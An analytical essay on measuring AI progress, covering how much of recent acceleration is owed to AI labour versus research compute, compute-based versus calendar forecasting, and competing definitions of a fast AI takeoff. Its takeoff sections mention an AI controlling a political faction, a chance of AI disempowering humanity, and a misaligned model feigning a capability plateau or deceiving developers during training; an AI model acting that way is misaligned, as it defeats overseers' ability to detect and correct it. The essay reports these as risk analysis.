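Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. If research compute keeps growing as before, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But their company now has more ideas worth testing, so it has good reason to double its research compute too. That speeds up progress by another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, which doubles the pace overall. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%.

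Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% unexplained. For a twofold acceleration, that makes AI's contribution about 1.36-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

The split depends on the cost of adding research compute. Tadepalli assumes that each additional unit costs the same, but a company that takes chips away from serving customers or training models may find that each further unit costs more. According to Barlark, AI's share returns to 80% if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold every time research compute doubles. If labour and compute complement each other more strongly than in his formula, AI's share stays below 75% even when that cost rises fourfold.

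Tadepalli infers mainly from Anthropic's incentives that the company added this much research compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, states instead that only labour has accelerated and compute growth has not. If Davidson is right, the extra compute in Tadepalli's model doesn't exist, and AI labour contributed more than the model implies.

Public spending figures don't settle whether AI progress or its inputs have sped up. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. A steady fourfold increase every year is already part of the old trend, so compute would have to grow faster than that, at least for research, to explain an acceleration. If total compute grew fourfold in a year and the share for research rose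 from 20% to 40%, research compute would have grown eightfold. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would then be 37% faster than on the old trend, with no change in labour.

Even with perfect data, how we split the credit between AI and compute would depend on what we want to know. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers so productive, then without AI it would not have bought that compute, and AI could fairly get credit for the compute's contribution as well as its own. But regulators who want to know how much a limit on research compute would slow progress need to measure compute's contribution separately. Tadepalli has the regulators' question in mind, and his result leads him to favour such limits.

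Hiring is another possible explanation. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. He guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. As with compute, this explains a break only if hiring sped up.

### One break per company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. On this account, the industry's 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, a change of about the same size as OpenAI's. This later change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's version of the index or its unreleased models.

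Each company seems to have doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had caused a second, industry-wide acceleration on top of the first, the fastest company might now be progressing four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that the second break could be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so after doubling its pace it could catch up and take the lead.

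This would help explain why METR's estimate drops from about 2 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. It also partly agrees with METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what has kept the pace high since then. Davidson takes a middle position, attributing some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made models easier to improve with a given amount of research. Most of his remaining update concerns AI labour.

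Anthropic's first break could be due to AI assistance or to late reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's progress could help distinguish the two. OpenAI has already had its speed-up from reinforcement learning, but it uses coding agents heavily, so it should speed up again if they accelerate research. A second lasting increase in the slope of its ECI scores would therefore favour AI assistance. OpenAI's loss did improve faster in 2026, but gw's catch-up explanation could also account for that, and the capability indexes show no matching break. So far the evidence doesn't strongly favour AI assistance over late reinforcement learning.

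### Does "faster" depend on the vertical axis?

All these comparisons assume that a point on an index means the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2023. Gregory Lewis denies this in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (August 2026). If a person's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, they have taken two equal steps on a logistic scale, but they haven't gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The ECI uses such a scale. IQ is similar, since the step from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Lewis compares pretraining loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not in proportion to it.

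OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year, and Anthropic's by about 0.05 a year, judging by the 0.013 difference between its unreleased models from August and November 2026. OpenAI's loss therefore seems to be falling three times as fast in absolute terms, but both are falling by about a fifth a year in percentage terms, because Anthropic's losses are much lower to begin with. Neither comparison shows which company is making more progress, because the companies test on different text and nobody knows how low either loss can go.

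An analyst can turn any steady acceleration into a straight line by rescaling the vertical axis, but rescaling doesn't change how long it takes to get from one score to another. If one company goes from a score of 140 to 150 in six months and another takes a year, the first is faster over that range on every scale that keeps the scores in order. Comparing two companies over the same range is therefore safer than comparing one company's early progress with its later progress.

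nostalgebraist's observation helps here. If the ECI exaggerated progress above some score, every company would appear to speed up at that score. OpenAI's models sped up after GPT-4o, which scores 127 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude models passed through 130, 133 and 140 before Anthropic's break in late 2025. An uneven scale might explain one of these breaks, but it would struggle to explain both.

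This test does not answer Lewis's second objection, that benchmarks and models influence each other. Developers train for the tasks that benchmarks contain, and benchmark makers choose tasks that suit current models. The same measurement flaw could therefore have made both the ECI and METR's time horizon speed up in 2024, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. dprkay worries that this process could also make index scores rise in straight lines however the models' abilities change. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may have sped up a great deal on checkable tasks and much less elsewhere, as METR's results on tasks that require judgement also suggest. In that case, a single figure for AI as a whole would be misleading.

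Revenue has more natural units, since a dollar is worth about the same from one year to the next. Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company grows faster than before.

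An invented example shows how this works without either company speeding up:

| Year | Company A, 3.5-fold growth | Company B, 10-fold growth | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 3 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 4 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Customers may well care more about the total, but the acceleration didn't come from a change inside either company. The frontier ECI trend can mislead in a similar way when the lead passes from one company to another, so it helps to plot each company separately before looking for a cause.

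### What data would separate the explanations?

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the input axis, wait for more models, or look at each company separately.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grew faster | The break disappears against training compute | Training compute for each model |
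| OpenAI used stored research and a compute overhang | The fall in loss slows once both are used up | Losses of the next few models, and the dates of the main improvements |
| Reinforcement learning took off at different times | Each company speeds up once, when it scales up this training | Reinforcement learning compute for each model |
| Research compute grew faster | Research compute exceeds its old trend before the models speed up | Monthly compute for experiments over several years |
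| AI does more of the research | Progress speeds up even at companies that already had their reinforcement learning boost | AI's share of the work, and comparisons between teams with and without new AI tools |
| The scales exaggerate recent progress | The break is missing on tasks that developers did not train for | Old and new models' results on the same new tasks |

Some of these data exist but are not public. METR saw Anthropic's figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute in each area, but could not publish most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published loss by date. Raschka has asked for the same plot against training compute, which would be one of the simplest requests to meet. Readers could test for a break even if the plot showed compute only relative to an undisclosed starting point.

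Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, but a single snapshot can't show whether the share used for research rose before the models improved. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require the same figures for 2024 and 2025. For AI labour, the strongest evidence would come from giving a new model to some research teams a few months before others and comparing how much each team achieves with the same compute. A company could do this while rolling out its next internal model, though the teams that wait would work more slowly.

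## Do trends in time or trends in compute forecast better?

Extending a trend in time requires only a date, while extending a trend in compute also requires a guess about how fast compute will grow. That guess may be wrong, but making it lets the forecaster allow for a slowdown or surge in compute growth. The two methods give the same forecast as long as compute grows at a steady rate, so data from such a period can hardly show which is better.

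### Why steady growth hides the difference

Suppose time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year (a doubling every seven months) while training compute grows fivefold a year. Two formulas then describe the same data:

time horizon ∝ 3.3^years

time horizon ∝ compute^0.74

Trends in time and trends in compute fit equally well while compute grows 5-fold a year. If time horizons scale as compute to the power 0.74, they grow 3.3-fold a year (5^0.74 ≈ 3.3), which matches the trend in time. If compute growth later drops to 2.2-fold a year, the trend in time still predicts 3.3-fold annual growth in time horizons, but the trend in compute predicts only 1.8-fold.

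The same problem arises with other technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a product falls exponentially with time, as e^(−mt). Under Wright's law, it falls as a power of cumulative production, x^(−w). If production grows as e^(gt), the two laws are equivalent, with w = m/g. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues fitted both laws to early data on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, and forecast the rest. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The measured values of w were also close to m/g, as expected if production grows exponentially. But Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know in advance.

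Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a similar test on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They predicted scores from pretraining compute or release date, either directly or by first predicting a general measure of capability. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. The other was a single score that summarises several benchmarks. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

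| Method | Using compute | Using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Predict the Elo rating first | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Predict the summary score first | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For frontier models, release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, even though the test supplied the compute figures that a real forecaster would have had to predict. When Pimpale and colleagues included models behind the frontier, compute gave better forecasts, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. This makes sense because large and small models can come out in the same month, and a forecast based only on release date treats them the same. The frontier results rest on few models, so they are only weak evidence in favour of release date.

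The effects of time and of an input such as compute can be separated only over a period when the input did not grow exponentially. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied such a period, American arms production during the Second World War. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across more than 500 products and several other data sets, experience and a time trend explained roughly equal parts of the fall in costs. If AI progress divided the same way between compute and time, halving the growth rate of compute would slow progress by about a quarter. However, there is no particular reason to expect the same split in AI, and the split varied a great deal between products.

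### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues make the strongest case for compute. They start from the assumption that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. Measuring growth in logarithms, this gives:

growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here s is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. They then apply the standard equation for research progress from the section on research effort, with experimental compute as the only input. After a transition that they expect to take months, algorithms improve r times as fast as experimental compute grows. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, then:

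growth in time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth in research compute

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so s, the growth rate of time horizons divided by that of compute, must have been roughly constant too. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same, and almost 8 times as long once methods have improved in response.

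They tested whether s is constant on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share nearly the same methods but differ in compute. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 points gave an R² of 0.906, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Replacing each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss raised R² to 0.949.

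This is reasonable evidence that time horizons grow as a power of training compute, at least over the four orders of magnitude tested. But the test doesn't address the more doubtful assumption that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other theories would predict the same straight lines.

### A seven-year delay

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in 2025. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, then slows. With that slowdown, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

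A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it starts. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year after that would arrive one year late, and one due five years after would arrive five years late. The delays would also be longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

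The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research, so it leaves out any feedback loop driven by AI labour. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops being accurate if such a loop begins.

Accounting for growth in human research staff changes the result little. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, and if the equation includes labour, halving compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, research labour would have to grow more than tenfold a year to fully make up for the halving. Human hiring couldn't come close to that, but AI systems that did most of the research might.

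### What happened to the projection in 2026

OpenAI's plans have grown since that forecast. In February 2026 the company gave investors a spending target of about $600 billion by 2030, but a July presentation put spending at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The July figure also includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026.

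Even the larger plan implies slower growth. Epoch AI (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If spending grew from there by a constant factor, it would need to grow about 1.45-fold a year to total $600 billion over five years, and about 1.65-fold to total $856 billion. Both rates are far below the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year and research keeps its share of compute, the larger plan cuts the growth of research compute by about 40%, and the smaller one by about half. Under Whitfill and colleagues' theory, the growth of time horizons would slow by the same proportions.

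Such plans are uncertain. OpenAI presented its February target as scaled back from earlier ambitions, but five months later the target was 43% higher. Fast growth in 2026 doesn't refute the original projection either, which had compute growth slowing only around 2028.

Recent years count against strict proportionality. The doubling time for METR's time horizon fell from seven months to about four. If compute alone had caused this, its growth would have had to rise from fivefold to about 17-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models stayed on its fivefold trend. OpenAI's total research and development spending also grew too slowly to explain the change, rising about 2.5-fold in 2025 by TechSpot's figures. But the old trend in time failed too, since extending the seven-month doubling would have predicted too little progress.

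### Why trends in time can outlast their causes

The case for forecasting from trends in time is that AI companies switch between inputs. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly because it was larger, while o1's advance came from reasoning. Despite such changes, progress on METR's measure stayed close to one trend line for years. If one method becomes expensive or slow, a company can put its money into another, so overall progress may be steadier than growth in any single input.

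OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this was because OpenAI could improve its models faster by scaling up post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in pretraining growth to the time needed to build data centres and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A forecast based on the compute of the final training run would have predicted that GPT-5 would perform worse than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 set a new state of the art.

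Whitfill and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting all research compute. Final training runs use only a small part of it, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Under Whitfill and colleagues' theory, a company can therefore get better results from a smaller final run, as long as its total research compute keeps growing.

Switching between inputs also has a limit, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference all need chips. A company that can't get a larger pretraining cluster can use its existing chips differently, but slower growth in its total chip supply affects every use. Steady past trends are therefore good evidence that progress can continue when one method stops producing gains, but much weaker evidence that it would continue through a general shortage of compute.

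### How fast can companies add compute?

Longer lead times, the delays between planning a project and using its results, could cause such a slowdown. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute (see the section on jumps), so investors would wait longer for returns before each expansion. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At 2.2-fold growth a year, its compute would have been worth a trillion dollars by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer delays to postpone this by some five years. Growth over the decade would then average about 1.5-fold a year, a little over half the original rate on a log scale.

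The estimate could be too pessimistic. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, and investors might commit more money before seeing returns. The threefold growth in OpenAI's spending in 2026 also exceeds the 2.2-fold rate Epoch AI started from. However, companies can't grow faster than the chip supply forever. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a company that bought a tenth of all new chips and increased its purchases fourfold a year would need the entire supply within five years.

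### What if compute stopped growing?

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, in which both compute and labour contribute to research. One of the model's developers ran it with growth in training and experimental compute stopping at different dates. The milestone in these runs is an "automated coder", an AI able to do all of an AI company's coding.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | From automated coder to superintelligence |
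|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

In these runs, companies keep their existing chips but stop adding more. If they stop in 2027, reaching an automated coder takes about 12 more years instead of three. Stopping in 2029 delays it by only about a year, because companies have had two more years to accumulate chips and most of the necessary progress has already happened.

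The developer also gave a rough calculation that explains the fourfold slowdown. Ten times as much experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while 100 times as much human coding labour raises it only two- to threefold. At the expected growth rates, compute therefore provides about 70% of the growth in research effort. If compute stops growing, software progress slows towards 30% of its expected pace, averaging about half that pace over the first 12 years. If software accounts for about half of all AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, total progress falls to about a quarter of its expected pace.

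The result depends on that split. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. With software progress at half speed, total progress would fall to 30% to 40% of its old pace instead of 25%. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, by contrast, time horizons would eventually stop growing, because only additional compute can sustain algorithmic progress.

### Which observations would favour each axis?

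A large, lasting change in compute growth would provide the best test. Suppose time horizons double every four months and the growth of research compute then halves in logarithms. The forecasts soon diverge:

| Assumption | New doubling time | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress follows time | 4 months | 64-fold |
| Half follows compute, half follows time | 5.3 months | 23-fold |
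| Compute and human labour drive research | 7.3 months | 10-fold |
| Compute alone drives research | 8 months | 8-fold |

After six months, the highest and lowest forecasts would differ by a factor of only 1.7. New compute also takes time to affect released models, so a fair test would probably need two years or more. Even then, it would not easily distinguish the last two rows.

Measurement is another difficulty. METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved most of its tasks. Correcting one modelling error lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction is equivalent to about six weeks of progress, too little to matter much when forecasts differ by years. A lack of tasks long enough to measure the next models would be a more serious problem.

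A surge in compute could also serve as a test. If OpenAI's research compute grows unusually fast because of its higher spending in late 2026, the compute trend predicts faster progress once those chips are in use. But a company may be able to buy more compute because its models are improving for other reasons and attracting investment. Lafond and colleagues avoided a similar problem because military needs, not falling costs, determined how many weapons the government ordered. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a chip shortage or construction delay unrelated to how well models were improving.

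If progress kept its old pace through such a shortage, that would be strong evidence against the compute axis, but it wouldn't show that progress follows time. AI systems might have taken over enough research to make up for the missing chips. In that case, progress could speed up once the shortage ended, and a trend in time would miss the speedup. Data on how much research AI systems did before and during the shortage would help show whether they had made up for the missing chips or progress didn't depend on compute.

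## How do the main definitions of a sudden AI takeoff choose their axis?

People who argue about AI takeoff often disagree about what counts as fast. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Matthew Barnett complains that when he asks people who argue for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff to define it, they give a meaning he didn't expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff speed by the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, Bostrom considered a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and work out how to align AI with human interests. Later definitions either measure from an earlier starting point or don't use calendar time.

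### World output against the date

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. The four-year period has to end first because output will normally double over any four years that include a one-year doubling. The test's horizontal axis is the date and its vertical axis is world output, so it doesn't involve any input to AI development.

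*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can replace human labour perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to one unit. With some growth in human output, the total more than doubled over those four years, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

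If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output rises by only about a quarter in the four years before that, so this takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases, so the test measures how fast output grows, not how evenly. In this simple case, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is a little above threefold growth a year.

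In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that output may lag behind the events that matter. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Output could begin to accelerate years before or after that point. A political or military takeover might take less time than designing new products and building factories for them. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction, but AI has to be cheaper than people before it takes over ordinary jobs. Governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

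Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. The UK's population grew by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries, which was itself fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supports his case less than he had thought, and that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. But his argument about lags doesn't depend on the example.

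### Years ahead of an earlier trend

AI Impacts measures how early an advance arrives. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure of technology has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if longer.

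The method subtracts the years that passed, so catching up after a pause doesn't count as a discontinuity. In the earlier compute overhang example, a two-year pause ended with two years' worth of progress in one release. That is a discontinuity of zero years, even though the new model is a much bigger step than usual.

The result also depends on how the researchers extend the old trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential. Using those curves, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds 11 discontinuities of more than ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, but it finds none using a hyperbola. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

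A ten-year threshold is hard to meet in a field that moves as fast as AI. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as the estimates in the section on algorithms imply, a sudden 10,000-fold increase amounts to only 2.7 years of progress. The method would also miss a takeoff in which AI speeds up its own development. In the earlier example of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, the fourth doubling took 4.2 months and the fifth took 3, so the fifth came only about five weeks early. AI Impacts accepts that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, even if it looked much like one to people living through it.

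The method is better suited to measuring how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found discontinuities of more than ten years in 20 of them. Ten events put a technology more than a century ahead of a well-established trend. These figures are more like an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI cases had a discontinuity of more than ten years. These cases were AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.

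### A distance in effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts with an input and converts it into time. He defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized doing so. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI systems that would replace people.

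He calls the difference in training requirements between these two kinds of AI the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is that the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. The duration of takeoff is roughly the gap divided by the average speed at which developers cross it. For a gap of four tenfold increases, two different speeds give:

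4 ÷ 0.5 tenfold increases a year = 8 years

4 ÷ 2 tenfold increases a year = 2 years

The slower speed, about 3.2-fold a year, is Davidson's rough average for human investment without help from AI. The faster one, 100-fold a year, is a possibility he mentions in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The two cases have the same gap and the same capability at every point along it, and differ only in how fast the input grows.

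| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 3.2-fold annual growth | Years at 30-fold | Years at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 8 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 100 million-fold | 16 | 5.4 | 4 |

In Davidson's simulation, the speed changes as AI takes over more of the research. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without this effect and about 5 years with it. He also ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from his ranges of uncertainty. The median was about 3 years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5. One reason the median is below 5 years is that the gap can't be large if full automation turns out to be easy. If full automation takes only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the remaining gap can't be larger than a factor of 1,000.

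The starting point also affects the result, and Davidson calls his choice fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold might reflect a single success such as automated driving, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. If the same percentages refer to tasks in software and hardware research instead of tasks in the whole economy, the median rises from 2.9 to 4.3 years.

Davidson's definition concerns what AI could do, not what companies use it for. If AI is aligned, he expects its use to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks over about ten years, so a takeoff could be fast by his measure but slow by Christiano's. He also gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before its economic impact reaches $3 trillion a year, which supports Kokotajlo's objection. But Davidson's measure can't show when that danger would arise either, because his model doesn't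 predict when AI will become good at skills such as deception.

### Continuous in time or in learning effort?

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) distinguishes continuity in real time from continuity in learning effort. He values continuity because, if AI doesn't jump from harmless to dangerous, there will be models in between that try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers who regularly test for deception during training could catch such a model, study it and halt the training. They would probably get more than one attempt at alignment.

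A commenter asks how much continuity helps if a new algorithm reaches the level of a preschooler in its first 24 hours of training and superintelligence in the next 24. Capability would rise continuously, but each intermediate system would exist for at most a few hours. Kulveit replies that such a fast learner would probably have had precursors, and that sensible developers would stop the training at roughly human level. Another commenter points out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have reached a plateau there. So intermediate systems only help if developers detect them in time.

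Another commenter shows how replacing time with an input can create a jump. If AI begins to improve itself on a fixed amount of computing power, its capability rises smoothly over time but vertically on a compute axis. Reasoning models' scores rose similarly when plotted against pretraining loss. A curve plotted against learning effort is therefore smooth only if the axis includes all the important kinds of effort.

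### Two histories, four verdicts

Two invented histories show how far apart the definitions can be.

In history A, effective compute grows 100-fold a year, and each tenfold increase lets AI do another 20% of all work. AI's share of work rises from 20% to 100% in two years. Developers release slightly better models every few weeks, companies adopt them immediately, and AI output grows tenfold a year.

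In history B, the share of work that AI can do rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 20%. A year later, a single new model can do all of it, and developers find that no intermediate amount of training produces a model with intermediate abilities. Companies take so long to adopt the new model that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

| Definition | History A | History B |
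|---|---|---|
| Christiano: growth of world output | Fast | Slow |
| AI Impacts: years ahead of trend | No discontinuity | 79 years |
| Davidson: time from 20% to 100% | 2 years | At most 1 year |
| Kulveit: learning effort | Continuous | Discontinuous |

Two people could both say they expect a fast takeoff when one is worried about the speed of history A and the other about the missing steps in history B.

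### Does calendar time or the cause matter more?

The argument for calendar time is that people and institutions need months or years to respond to AI progress, however it is plotted. A legislature doesn't pass laws faster because companies have multiplied their compute. One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* expects that humanity would squander a two-year transition but thinks a 30-year one would be very different. Another is mainly concerned with whether AI changes faster than we can effectively respond. If it does, they think it matters little whether capability rose smoothly with compute.

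The argument for using a causal input as the axis is that a forecast based on the date alone misses changes in how quickly that input grows. If compute produces capabilities, for example, the pace of progress over time depends on how quickly companies spend money and build data centres.

The table of gaps shows that two transitions can take the same calendar time but span very different increases in effective compute. A 10-fold gap crossed at 3.2-fold a year and a 10,000-fold gap crossed at 100-fold a year both take two years. If growth in the second case fell to 3.2-fold a year, that transition would take eight years. If developers train a new model after every 3.2-fold increase in effective compute, there is one model between the two ends of the smaller gap and seven between the ends of the larger one.

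Plotting progress against calendar time shows how long people have to respond, while plotting it against a causal input explains why they have that long and what could change it. Much of the dispute over whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other. For example, even if capability rises smoothly with compute, there may not be plenty of time. Even assuming that progress is continuous, Davidson gives about a 15% chance in his companion post that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five.

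Many people have used “slow” to mean smooth, which adds to the confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because early systems can help build later ones. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

"Continuous" is hardly better, and there is a good case for dropping it, because it doesn't tell us whether future progress will resemble past progress, which is often the real disagreement. An S-curve is continuous, but its early part gives little indication of where it will level off, while a staircase with equal steps is discontinuous but easy to predict after the first few. "Regular" would express that kind of predictability more clearly. Kulveit uses "continuous" to mean that there will be systems in between, which is important, but it is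 easier to say that directly and add how long those systems will last.

### Can a little more input produce a very large gain?

Even when both sides use the same input axis, they can disagree about how much capability a small addition of input can bring. In Davidson's terms, they disagree about the size of the effective FLOP gap. Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on the chips they design is a separate case, because a feedback loop like theirs can produce a sudden takeoff without unusually large returns to effort.

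Brains provide the main evidence for a small gap. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees but can do far more kinds of work. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, would need only about ten times the compute. Among people, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this ("heroically", in his word) to 120 extra points for a brain ten times as large, which seems to him enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need about 100 times the compute.

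AI Impacts doubts that evolution shows this. Evolution didn't select apes for science or engineering, so chimpanzees tell us little about what a brain of their size could do if it were optimized for such work. AI developers try to make every generation of models useful, so we would expect them to find more of the intermediate steps. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to superior individual intelligence.

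Comparing language models suggests a larger gap. Davidson puts the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 300-fold and guesses that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or nearly 100,000 times the compute. The comparisons with brains also treat intelligence as a single scale, but AI's strengths are very uneven, so it might do 20% of work long before it can do the rest. Davidson notes that machines may already have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, using methods that were nowhere near automating everything.

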